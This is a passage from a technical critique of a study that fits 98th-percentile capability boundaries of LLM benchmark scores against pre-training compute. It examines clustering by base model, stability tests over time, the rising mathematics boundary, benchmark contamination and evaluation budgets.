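Even a correlation that would be hard to notice removes most of the information. The calculation may still overstate how much remains, because it treats the 26 bases as independent. Llama and Qwen models account for about 80% of the derivatives, and bases from one company often share training data and methods.

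Clustering also makes ordinary significance tests too optimistic. Suppose 40 of 1,000 new models exceed an old boundary that only 20 should exceed. If the models were independent, this excess would be 4.5 standard deviations, overwhelming evidence that the boundary had moved. If the new models were spread over base models in the same proportions as the 2,694 models and ρ were 0.05, the excess would be only 1.8 standard deviations, which could plausibly be chance.

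Econometricians face the same problem with pupils in classrooms or repeated observations of one person. Yoon and Galvao (2020), in *Cluster robust covariance matrix estimation in panel quantile regression*, warn that conventional standard errors can seriously understate the uncertainty when a person's outcomes are correlated over time. Their models give each person a separate intercept. Giving each base model its own intercept wouldn't work here, because all derivatives of a base have the same compute, so the intercepts would absorb the entire effect of compute.

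Parente and Santos Silva (2016), in *Quantile Regression with Clustered Data*, prove that quantile regression still converges to the correct curve when observations within a cluster are correlated, though the standard errors need a different formula. The result applies as the number of independent clusters grows, so it offers limited reassurance when the clusters are a few dozen base models.

Resampling whole base models, with all their derivatives, and refitting the curve each time would give more realistic error bars. With 26 bases, 36% of the resamples would contain no Llama-3-8B derivatives. The spread of the refitted curves would show how much the boundary depends on a few popular bases.

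*Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (Hagemann, 2014) presents a method that keeps all the data in every refit. Each observation pulls the fitted curve up or down by an amount that depends on which side of the curve it lies. The method adds up these pulls within each cluster and multiplies each total by a random number with mean zero and variance one. It then adds the resulting disturbance to the fitting problem, solves it again, and repeats this many times. Since all observations in a cluster get the same random number, the variation between the solutions reflects the dependence within clusters.

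The method did well in Hagemann's simulations, even with few clusters of unequal size. But the supporting theory covers linear curves and assumes that there are many clusters, each small compared with the number of clusters. The leaderboard has only 26 counted clusters, one of which contains 633 models.

These precautions matter most for extreme quantiles. A median has half the data on each side, so most clusters help determine it. Only about 73 models in the full dataset lie above the 0.98-quantile, and if most of them derive from a few base models, the boundary's height depends largely on those few.

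The theory of extreme quantiles normally assumes that extreme events do not cluster. *Extremal Quantile Regression* describes this condition, under which one market crash, for example, is unlikely to directly follow another. When the condition holds, estimates behave as if the observations were independent. It is doubtful on a leaderboard, where people copy and merge successful models. Yet calling the boundary attainable relies on the premise that teams can copy the best recipes. More copying makes that description more reasonable, but it also leaves less independent evidence for the boundary's height.

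The rule of thumb of at least 15 to 20 observations beyond the quantile is harder to meet at a single budget. According to *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009), if a predictor picks out a small subgroup, those observations must all come from that subgroup. At the 0.98-quantile, 15 observations beyond the curve require 750 models, and no base model in the count has that many.

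Zhang and colleagues publish no confidence bands. They do use an approximate variance to choose which models to evaluate on a limited budget, but they calculate it as if each model were an independent observation. Until someone publishes bands that account for clustering, a developer can refit the curve several times, leaving out a different popular base model each time. If leaving one out moves the attainable score by 0.05, an error bar smaller than that would be hard to believe.

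### A population that includes the developer

Even a perfect estimate of the leaderboard's boundary could be wrong for the next model, because the people who submit models may change. Zhang and colleagues concede that selection could shift the boundary.

Suppose that skilled teams submit 10% of the models at some budget, that 20% of their models exceed the boundary, and that nobody else's do, so 2% of all models exceed it. If the skilled teams' share of submissions doubles, 4% of models exceed the boundary, even though no team has improved. If their share instead halves while their success rate doubles to 40%, the total stays at 2%, and the boundary still looks calibrated even though the teams most relevant to a serious developer have improved rapidly. Tests on later models can therefore detect a change in the population, but they can't establish its cause on their own.

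The base models are a selected group too. The 26 in the count come from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A company may never release a model whose pre-training went badly, and few people would fine-tune it if it did. The boundary therefore mostly describes what people achieved by starting from someone else's successful base model.

Prescriptive scaling concerns training a model from scratch, which adds the risk that the base model turns out worse than the published ones. Even extensive copying in post-training may not make up for that. A company that already trains base models as good as Alibaba's or Meta's can largely ignore this risk. A newcomer should first train a few small models and check that they score as well as published base models with the same compute.

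## Do boundaries fitted on older models hold for newer ones?

A capability boundary fitted to past models helps a developer budget for a training run only if it still holds when the new model is finished, months later. To check this, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the models of one period and counted how many models of the next period scored above it. They conclude in their lay summary that the boundaries remain stable over time for most tasks, with mathematical reasoning as the notable exception.

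There is good evidence that the mathematics boundary moved, but weaker evidence that the others did not, mainly because the test can hardly detect when a fitted boundary is too high.

### Three tests, each one period ahead

The four leaderboard periods allow three tests, which Zhang and colleagues also used to compare curve shapes. Each curve uses data from a single period, so the July–September 2024 curve excludes all models released earlier.

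A boundary fitted on older models can fail for newer ones because developers have learned to get higher scores from the same compute, or because its S-shape is wrong at larger compute budgets. These tests can only detect failures within the older models' compute range, because they exclude newer models outside it.

Coverage is the share of models that score at or below the curve. Suppose 400 newer models take part in a test at τ = 0.98. If the old boundary still holds, about 392 of them should be at or below it and 8 above. Suppose 20 are above instead. Coverage is then 380/400 = 0.95, and

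coverage error = 0.95 − 0.98 = −0.03

The negative sign means under-coverage, where too many newer models beat the curve. If only 2 of the 400 were above it, the error would be +0.015. The error depends only on how many models beat the curve, so it would be −0.03 whether the 20 models beat it by 0.01 or by 0.30.

### Results by benchmark

The reanalysis gives the signed coverage error for every test. Its averages agree to four decimals with those from the original code.

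| Benchmark | Tested on July–Sept 2024 | Tested on Oct–Dec 2024 | Tested on Jan–March 2025 | Average of the three tests | Average on the models used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | −0.050 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| IFEval | −0.067 | −0.008 | +0.019 | −0.018 | +0.015 |
| BBH | +0.014 | +0.016 | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.017 |
| GPQA | +0.020 | +0.018 | +0.014 | +0.017 | +0.019 |
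| MuSR | +0.016 | +0.018 | +0.013 | +0.015 | +0.018 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.005 | +0.014 | +0.017 | +0.012 | +0.016 |

On MATH Level 5, newer models scored above the old curve more often than expected in all three tests. Across the tests, 48 in every 1,000 did so, compared with the 20 expected if the curve were still the correct 0.98-quantile. If the models were independent, the probability of such an excess would be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸, but many of them share a base model, so the evidence is much weaker than that. The presence of an excess in all three tests is a better reason to believe that the boundary rose.

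IFEval's average error of −0.018 comes mainly from the first test, where 8.7% of the newer models scored above the curve, compared with 2.8% in the second test and 0.1% in the third. That average gives each test equal weight, although the first has the fewest models. If every model counts equally, 2.56% scored above the curve and the error shrinks to −0.006. The first test was also the hardest, because its curve was fitted to models from a two-year period, some of them much older than the models in the test.

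IFEval's boundary may have risen once and then stayed there. By the third test, the fitting data included the higher scores, so newer models had a higher curve to beat, and the positive error doesn't mean that scores returned to their old level. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they plotted scores against parameter count instead of compute. For a given model size, the IFEval and MATH Level 5 boundaries rose at first and tended to settle in later periods. This settling fits the IFEval counts better than the mathematics counts, since 5.1% of the newest models still beat the previous quarter's mathematics curve.

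On the other four benchmarks, all twelve errors are positive, so in every case fewer than 2% of the newer models scored above the old curve. These are the four multiple-choice benchmarks, so the scoring method may explain part of the difference.

### What to compare the errors with

The curves all have positive coverage errors even on the models used to fit them (last column of the table), mostly because smoothing the loss pushes the curves up. Zero is therefore a poor baseline for judging the error on newer models. On GPQA, for example, only about 0.07% of the models used for fitting lie above the curve, and that share could grow almost thirtyfold among newer models before the error turned negative.

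The share of models above the curve rose from this starting point on all six benchmarks. On BBH, it went from about 0.3% of the models used for fitting to 0.8% of the newer ones. Some rise is normal, because a curve usually fits its own data better than new data.

To help separate this normal rise from the effect of time, the reanalysis repeats the tests with five random assignments of the models to the four periods. With the real dates, the average error on BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro was 0.039 higher than on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. With shuffled dates, the gap was 0.009. Shuffling the dates changed the error on MATH Level 5 from −0.031 to +0.003, and on IFEval from −0.018 to +0.0125.

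Release dates therefore matter on those two benchmarks. The gap remaining after shuffling probably comes from the smoothing, which affects coverage more where scores are close together.

For the other four benchmarks, the shuffled figures imply an average error of about +0.017, compared with +0.014 for the real dates. That means about 0.6% of newer models beat the old curves, compared with the 0.3% expected from a random split. The difference could easily be due to chance, given only five shuffles and so many related models. It could also be a slow rise that the test is too coarse to confirm.

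### The limits of "within 2%"

Zhang and colleagues describe the coverage errors, on the models used for fitting and on later ones, as "on the order of 1%-2%" across tasks and periods. Fifteen of the 18 errors in the tests on later models are no larger than two percentage points. The exceptions are the first IFEval test and the first and third mathematics tests.

This agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so at τ = 0.98 the error can't exceed +0.02, however badly placed the curve is. Thirteen of the 18 errors are positive, so they had to fall within two points. Only negative errors can be off by more than two points, and three of the five negative errors are.

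In the first GPQA test, the coverage error of +0.020 means that no newer model scored above the old curve. The error would be the same if the curve were 0.05 or 0.20 higher, so the test rarely reveals that a curve is too high. This is the more harmful mistake for a developer, who would then plan for a score that the training budget can't achieve. The test is much better at detecting when competitors' models are stronger than expected.

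Zhang and colleagues also report the pinball loss, which depends on distance but rises only slightly when a curve is too high. Raising a curve by 0.05 adds at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the average sharp pinball loss. On GPQA, that shift is almost a fifth of the 0.26 range of raw scores.

The sigmoid's average loss on later models is 0.00493, so an increase of 0.001 would still be noticeable when comparing two curves on the same models. With only one curve, it is much harder to recognise, because the loss also depends on how far ordinary models fall below the boundary. If a new quarter brought many poor fine-tunes that scored 0.10 lower on average than the previous quarter's models, the average loss would rise by about 0.002 even if the boundary stayed the same.

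A more informative test would be to fit a second curve to the newer models and report the difference in height between the two curves at several compute budgets. Zhang and colleagues plot such pairs of curves for consecutive periods but don't publish a table of the differences. A developer would learn more from a result such as "the boundary rose by 0.04 at 10²⁴ FLOPs" than from a coverage error of −0.03.

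Repeating the coverage test at a lower quantile would also help. At τ = 0.90 the error could reach +0.10, so a curve that is too high would be easier to detect. Five times as many models should lie above the 0.90 curve as above the 0.98 curve, so a few unusual ones would matter less. A stable 0.90-quantile wouldn't prove that the 0.98-quantile was stable too, but a large shift would be a useful warning.

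### Single models decide the figure for a small bin

Coverage can be correct overall but wrong at particular compute budgets. Suppose 500 newer models have small budgets and none scores above the curve, while another 500 have large budgets and 4% do. Overall, 2% score above the curve, as expected for a 98th-percentile curve, so the coverage error is zero. But the curve is too low at large budgets and perhaps too high at small ones.

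Zhang and colleagues also calculated coverage in separate bins of log-compute. The largest deviations were in a few bins at middle to high compute. On BBH, GPQA and MuSR, the errors were mild across the bins.

Splitting the models this way leaves few in each bin. In a bin of 30 models, an average of 0.6 would lie above a perfect 0.98-quantile curve. The actual count must be a whole number, so even a perfect curve will show an error. The next table gives the possible results, assuming that the models are independent.

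| Models above the curve | Coverage error in the bin | Probability if the curve is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.020 | 55% |
| 1 | −0.013 | 33% |
| 2 | −0.047 | 10% |
| 3 or more | −0.080 or lower | 2% |

A single model changes a bin's error by 0.033. Even with a perfect curve, on average one in eight such bins would have an error of −0.047 or worse, which would look like a local failure on a chart of all the bins.

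By the same arithmetic, a perfect curve would have a calibration error of about 2.2% in bins of 30 models and 1.1% in bins of 100. The sigmoid's published error of 2.21% on later models is therefore consistent with a perfect curve if the bins are small, but a curve too high to be useful would have about the same error in bins of any size.

It is also unclear which bins the figures use. Zhang and colleagues describe bins drawn from the older models and reused for the newer ones, but according to the reanalysis, the released code draws new bins from the newer models when it calculates the calibration error. With 30 to 100 models per bin, moving a boundary between bins can change the result noticeably.

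A large deviation in one bin could also reflect a peculiarity of a popular base model, such as Llama-3-8B near 7 × 10²³ FLOPs. Before concluding that the same compute now yields higher attainable scores, a developer should check whether the models above the curve were built on several base models.

### Models that were never on the leaderboard

Proteus-2k is a collection of extra models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves. Its newest models came out about a year after the last leaderboard period, so it allows a test over a longer time span. Hugging Face lists the released file at about 2,450 rows.

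Zhang and colleagues made two comparisons. First, they fitted separate boundaries to leaderboard models and Proteus-2k models released in the same period, before the leaderboard closed. Because the release dates are roughly equal, this comparison mainly shows whether the choice of models affects the boundary. Second, they compared the leaderboard boundary for January to March 2025 with models released after the leaderboard closed. They separated derivatives of familiar base models from derivatives of new ones, because a new base could have pre-training improvements that fine-tunes of an old base would lack.

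In the reported results, the leaderboard boundaries still lay above the newer models' best scores on almost every task. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where several later models scored well above the old boundary. The boundary for that task rose mostly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at smaller budgets.

This is useful evidence against a large rise on the other benchmarks. If newer post-training methods had added 0.20 to attainable MMLU-Pro scores at every budget, the increase should have appeared in some of these models' scores.

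However, about 2% of models should score above a 0.98-quantile curve, or about 49 of 2,450 models drawn from the same population. Even at the 99.4% coverage that the published curves have on their own data, about 15 should score above the curve. If almost none did on most tasks, the old curves were too high for these models.

Zhang and colleagues chose most of these models by popularity, which could explain the missing high scores. Users may like a model because it is small, writes well or plays characters convincingly, and none of these requires a top score on GPQA. The best leaderboard entries probably received more tuning for the six tests.

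A weaker sample could hide a real rise over time. Suppose popular models score 0.03 lower at the top than leaderboard entries of the same date, and attainable scores rise by 0.03 in a year. The two effects would cancel, and the old boundary would appear to hold. The comparison within each period could reveal the first effect and make it possible to correct for it. Zhang and colleagues show the curves for these comparisons but give no coverage errors or differences in height, so a reader can't make the correction from the published numbers.

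The newest base models also supply only part of the data. If the boundary were correct, about 11 of the 565 models built on new bases would score above it. Many of these bases are small. The published breakdown includes 90 derivatives of Qwen3-4B, 42 of Gemma-3-1B and 39 of SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face. These families are new, but models of this size mostly test the boundary at compute budgets that developers had already explored.

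### Boundaries on the first leaderboard

On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, however, several of the six boundaries rose sharply between the first and second of the four periods, including those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

By the third period, all six benchmarks were saturated, meaning attainable scores had largely stopped improving. Extra compute also made little difference by then, except on MMLU.

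These results show that a boundary can move a long way in one period and then barely move in the next. The stability of the boundaries on BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro between mid-2024 and early 2025 therefore gives limited grounds for expecting the same on a new benchmark, especially one on which developers have only just begun to compete.

The older leaderboard also shows that a boundary can be stable but useless for planning. A flat boundary passes the coverage test as long as scores don't rise above it, but it doesn't help a developer choose between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs. It would be sensible to check that a boundary still rises with compute before testing whether it is stable.

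### How far ahead, and at what budgets

The rolling tests evaluate predictions one quarter ahead. The comparison with Proteus-2k extends to about a year, but it has no published coverage figures. Neither provides direct evidence for planning a model two years from now.

Even if each quarter's curve passes a test on the next quarter's models, a single curve may not hold for several quarters. Suppose that smoothing places each new curve 0.02 above the true boundary, which rises by 0.01 per quarter. Each curve would still be 0.01 too high when tested a quarter later, so it would pass. After eight quarters, though, the original curve would be 0.06 too low, and tests that use a newly fitted curve each quarter would miss this error. The released data would allow a harder test, in which a curve fitted to data up to June 2024 is tested without refitting on models from January to March 2025, but Zhang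 and colleagues report only tests on the next period.

Zhang and colleagues propose refitting the boundary when newer models systematically beat it. A developer can't use this method to predict when the boundary will shift, because the evidence for refitting appears only after someone has trained and released the better models.

The tests also include few models near the upper end of the familiar range. Across the three test periods, only 50 counted models derive from bases with 70 or 72 billion parameters, so about one of them would lie above a correct boundary. In the last period, the largest budget among bases with at least ten derivatives was about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, for Qwen2.5-14B. The only 70-billion-parameter base counted in that period was Llama-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained on about two trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. The final test therefore provides little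 evidence about budgets near 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, even where they fall within the permitted range.

The boundaries have not been tested above about 10²⁵ FLOPs, so a developer with a budget of 10²⁶ FLOPs would be relying only on the fitted S-shaped curve.

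## What post-training adds at a fixed budget, and why the mathematics boundary moves

The mathematics boundary rose between periods at the same pre-training compute, so something other than compute must have raised the scores. Post-training is the obvious candidate. Zhang and colleagues measured its contribution by taking the models that the leaderboard labels as official base models and calculating two differences for each:

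gap = boundary at the base model's compute − base model's score

lift = best score among its post-trained derivatives − base model's score

Post-training raises scores most on IFEval and MATH Level 5, and much less on MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the boundary. The pattern holds across the whole range of compute, although Zhang and colleagues show it in plots and don't give average gains.

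The lift tends to overstate what post-training does, because it compares one base model with the best of many derivatives. If 200 derivatives were all as good as their base model on GPQA and their errors were independent, the best of them would still score about 0.06 higher by luck. Luck could therefore explain part of the small lifts on GPQA.

Some of the gain on MATH Level 5 probably comes from learning to present an answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen base models on MATH-500, which has 500 problems from the same collection as MATH Level 5. Applying the official chat template sharply lowered the base models' accuracy. For one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, much of the apparent gain from later reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template.

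### Why base scores are less orderly

Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts a base model's raw score, because base scores fall with rising compute more often than the post-trained boundary does. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since each base model contributes a single score, while the boundary summarises many derivatives and its formula prevents it from falling.

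Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) provide better support with a controlled experiment in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They fine-tuned base models from many families on the same multiple-choice questions, then tested them on MMLU. Among models trained before November 2023, a straight line in log-compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 family scored much higher than Llama 2 at equal compute, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. After the full fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

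Base models differ in how much practice they have had with a type of question, and post-training can even out these differences. Base model scores can also understate the benefit of size. On MuSR, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models had no clear advantage over smaller ones before post-training, but a much clearer one afterward.

### A boundary in size and time

To see how far small models had caught up with large ones, Zhang and colleagues fitted a second kind of boundary. It uses parameter count and release date instead of compute:

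logit(q(x, t)) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg(t) + θx·g(t)

Here q is the 0.98-quantile for models of log-size x released at time t, and φ(t) is a smooth time trend. The indicator g(t) is 0 before a cutoff date and 1 after it, so δ lets the boundary jump at that date. The effect of size is β before the cutoff and β + θ after it. They fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, using the leaderboard and their newer evaluations.

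| Estimate | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary for 13 billion parameters, earliest date | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Boundary for 13 billion parameters, latest date | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Effect of size, earliest date | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Effect of size, latest date | 0.76 | 0.47 |

At 13 billion parameters, the odds of a correct answer on the boundary rose about 500-fold on MATH Level 5 and about sixfold on MMLU-Pro.

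The effect of size at the latest date is larger on MATH Level 5, but larger models gain fewer points there because small models can already score close to the maximum. Assuming x is a natural logarithm, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters raises the boundary from 0.94 to 0.98 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.52 to about 0.70 on MMLU-Pro. The raw scores show the same pattern. Models above 13 billion parameters failed to beat the best earlier small model more often on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't remove the advantage of a larger base model on knowledge tests.

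These estimates have no error bars and describe the two ends of the time range, where a fitted trend is least certain. The earliest ones are hard to take literally, because a size effect of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro would mean that a model with 70 billion parameters had no higher attainable score than one with a billion. The estimate of 0.94 is more robust than it looks, because errors in logits shrink when converted to scores near the top of the range. Even if it were one logit too high, the boundary would still be at 0.85.

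### What 0.94 does to the older estimate

The compute boundary, fitted to leaderboard models up to March 2025, gave 0.54 on MATH Level 5 at 10²⁴ FLOPs. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because one is based on parameter count and the other on compute. A 13-billion-parameter model would need 12.8 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Still, the difference in compute is probably too small to explain the difference in scores. Wu and colleagues put the largest training set in the Qwen family at 36 trillion tokens. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on that many tokens would use 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than three times the older budget. The compute boundary rose by at most 0.54 over the 3.6 orders of magnitude between the smallest budgets in the data and 10²⁴. To explain the gap, it would have to rise another 0.40 in less than half an order of magnitude. Most of the gap more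 likely reflects the passage of time.

A developer who planned a model in early 2025 for release a year later, and assumed that 0.54 was close to the best attainable score, could therefore have been wrong by as much as 40 points. The estimate was useful only as a cautious guess at what top teams would reach. The error would have been worse for someone who used the old curve to estimate the compute needed for a score of 0.80. They would have concluded that it required well over 10²⁴ FLOPs, or that no amount of compute would be enough, when a change in training methods was about to bring that score within reach of modest-sized models.

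### Better post-training and better base models

Reinforcement learning on reasoning is a plausible cause of the rise, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem and reward the model for getting it right. The horizontal axis excludes the compute used for this reinforcement learning, so any improvement appears as a higher boundary at the same budget. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, scores on AIME 2024 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute.

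A model's score on a published test could still rise because it recalls the answers. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operators, which no existing model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with different rewards. When they rewarded correct answers, accuracy improved steadily and passed what they took to be the original model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve accuracy, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Reinforcement learning can therefore add real skill, at least in long calculations. Competition problems also require finding a method, which this experiment didn't test.

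The base models changed during the same months. Among the derivatives that Zhang and colleagues counted, the share built on Qwen2.5 rose from 4% in July–September 2024 to 31% in the next quarter and 41% in the one after. Alibaba's pre-training data for Qwen2.5 may have contained more and better mathematics, which would have raised the boundary even if post-training had not changed. Zhang and colleagues also report several striking outliers on MATH Level 5 among models released after the leaderboard closed, and these appear to be built on new base models.

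The leaderboard data could help separate the two causes. Llama-3-8B has at least 113 counted derivatives in every period, all with the same pre-training. If their top MATH Level 5 scores rose between periods, newer base models couldn't be the reason. If those scores stayed flat while the overall boundary rose, newer base models would more likely explain the rise. With so few models per quarter, the 0.90-quantile would be a safer measure than the 0.98-quantile. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

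### Practice on the kind of question

Developers can also raise scores by training models on the kind of question a benchmark contains, without using its actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating, but it makes comparisons between models misleading. The practice includes adding instruction data to pre-training and choosing pre-training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

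Researchers evaluated 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and estimated how much better models trained after November 2023 scored than older models at the same compute. The advantage was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 examples for multiple-choice questions and 600,000 for mathematics. The advantage shrank to about 0.005 on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Fine-tuning only the older models recreated a gap of similar size, 0.086 on MMLU and 0.223 on GSM8K.

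The effect was weaker on the tests used for the capability boundaries. The table shows the advantage of newer base models on the five tests tried.

| Benchmark | Before equal fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| BBH | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| MuSR | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| GPQA | 0.014 | 0.002 |

On MATH Level 5, equal practice removed only about a fifth of the advantage, and the rest remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice data matched the benchmark poorly, because MATH Level 5 has far more formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They have some evidence of a similar mismatch on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, while most of their practice questions had four. When they cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, equal practice reduced the advantage from 0.049 to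 0.016, which was no longer statistically significant.

Their results fit the stable boundaries well. If post-training can supply the practice that an older base model lacks, the best derivatives of old and new base models should score about the same on multiple-choice tests, even when the base models themselves don't. The results explain much less of the rise on MATH Level 5. Newer base models had a total advantage of only 0.016 there, and the newest models in the study date from mid-2024, before most of the rise.

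Practice is also hard to separate from skill in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on competition problems arguably counts as training on the test task when the test is made of competition problems. This matters to someone who reads the boundary as a measure of mathematical ability, though a developer who wants high scores on that test can ignore it. Someone concerned with ability can check by testing the same models on mathematics in an unfamiliar form.

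### Leaked problems

A model may also have seen the test problems themselves. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
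| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests appeared after the release of Qwen2.5, so its developers can't have trained on them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. This difference is hard to explain without leaked problems.

Leaks can make post-training look more effective than it is. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 accuracy rose noticeably, but the same training did little for a Llama model or harmed it. Random rewards brought no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems, so Wu and colleagues argue that the training helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. Such retrieval could also explain some of the best MATH Level 5 scores among Qwen2.5 derivatives.

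Leaks in Qwen2.5 can't explain the whole rise, however. The share of models above the old mathematics boundary peaked at about 7% in July–September 2024. If that share also holds for the 357 derivatives counted that quarter, about 25 of them were above the boundary, but only 14 of the 357 were built on Qwen2.5. Earlier Qwen models may have had leaks too, as Wu and colleagues note from previous work, and people who fine-tune models can also train them on test problems. The evidence shows that one popular family was trained on many of the test problems, but not how many points this added to the boundary.

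### The AIME 2025 shift test

Zhang and colleagues also looked for leaks using the date a test became public. AIME 2025 came out on 6 February 2025, so models released before then can't have trained on it. MATH-500 is older than every model in the comparison. If models released after that date do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict, leaked AIME problems are a possible reason.

The prediction rests on the S-shaped curve. Suppose that both scores are sigmoids in log-compute with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The logit of each score is then a straight line in z, and eliminating z leaves a straight line between the two logits. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted

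logit(AIME score) = α + β·logit(MATH-500 score) + γ·(1 if released after the AIME date, otherwise 0) + error

A positive γ means that newer models do better on AIME 2025 than expected. To avoid extrapolation, the comparison includes only the 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fall in the range that the two groups share, 28 from before the date and 62 from after it.

The estimate of γ is 0.58 logits, with a standard error of 0.33. A shift of this size is large enough to raise a predicted AIME score of 0.50 to 0.64, or one of 0.20 to 0.31. To calculate the p-value, the released code shuffles the "before" and "after" labels among models with similar MATH-500 scores. About 15% of the shuffles gave a shift at least as large as the real one (p = 0.15), so Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated scores, though they don't rule out a modest effect.

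The estimate is 1.77 times its standard error, so an ordinary one-sided test would give p ≈ 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The shuffling method is more cautious because it allows for a relation between the two logits that isn't quite straight. A result that depends so much on the choice of test is a poor basis for reassurance. The approximate 95% interval for γ runs from −0.06 to 1.21, which includes both no inflation and enough to raise a score of 0.50 to 0.77.

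In a check on the released data, raising every newer model's AIME score by 0.8 logits gave p = 0.0005. The data already contained a shift of 0.58 logits, so the check shows only that the test can detect a total shift of about 1.4 logits.

A significant result wouldn't have proved contamination either. Developers were releasing more models that reason at length at about the same time, and such models may gain more on hard AIME problems than on easier MATH-500 ones. That real progress would also make γ positive. Leaks in MATH-500 could make γ too low, because if newer models had memorised more of it, their predicted AIME scores would be too high. Wu and colleagues' findings make this a realistic concern.

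The test uses AIME 2025 scores from a separate collection of models, so it doesn't directly estimate how much leaked problems raised the MATH Level 5 boundary on the leaderboard.

### A possible effect of the scoring method

Zhang and colleagues describe the stable benchmarks as knowledge-intensive. That description fits MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but BBH and MuSR are reasoning tests, and their boundaries were just as stable. All four use multiple-choice scoring, which gives no credit for written reasoning. Models write out a response on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks whose boundaries moved.

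The same split separates the benchmarks where post-training adds a little from those where it adds a lot. Post-training may therefore also have improved reasoning on BBH, MuSR and GPQA in ways the scoring method doesn't measure.

This is only a hypothesis, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that the form of a test can create or remove a difference between old and new models. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, newer base models had almost no advantage over older ones at equal compute when the prompt left out the answer options and the software compared the probabilities of complete answers. The advantage was 0.120 when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one. Neither version involved written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test the hypothesis.

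A direct test would score models from an early and a late period on GPQA and BBH twice, once by comparing probabilities and once by grading a written solution. If the boundary rises over time only with written solutions, comparing probabilities has been understating progress. If it stays flat with both methods, the explanation based on knowledge becomes more convincing for GPQA, though BBH would still need a different explanation. Until someone runs this test, a developer whose model will reason in writing shouldn't treat the GPQA estimate of 0.42 at 10²⁴ FLOPs as close to the best score that budget allows.

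## Estimating the boundary from fewer evaluations

Rescoring thousands of models to see how written reasoning changes the GPQA boundary would be expensive, and so would fitting a boundary for a new benchmark. A researcher who knows every model's size and pre-training compute could cut the cost by testing only some of the models. Zhang and colleagues propose a method for choosing which ones to test and claim that it gives nearly the same curves for about a fifth of the cost.

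They measure the evaluation budget in parameters, so testing one model with 70 billion parameters uses as much of it as testing 140 models with half a billion. The budget for each period is a percentage of the total parameter count of its models. A small budget can therefore cover many small models. For example, the 786 models counted in October–December 2024 have about 7,300 billion parameters in total, going by the sizes in their names. A 5% budget would cover all 181 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, plus about one with 70 billion.

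### How each score constrains the curve

A model's score helps to estimate one of the S-shaped boundary's four parameters (y₀ and L for the floor and height, a and β for the climb) only if changing that parameter would move the curve at the model's log-compute. The gradient measures this. It lists how much the height of the curve changes per unit change in y₀, L, a and β, in that order:

j(z) = (1, σ, Lσ(1 − σ), zLσ(1 − σ))

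Here σ is short for σ(a + βz). The table gives the gradient for the invented boundary used earlier, with y₀ = 0.10, L = 0.60, a = −3, β = 1.5 and z counted from 10²¹ FLOPs.

| Compute (FLOPs) | y₀ | L | a | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10²³ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

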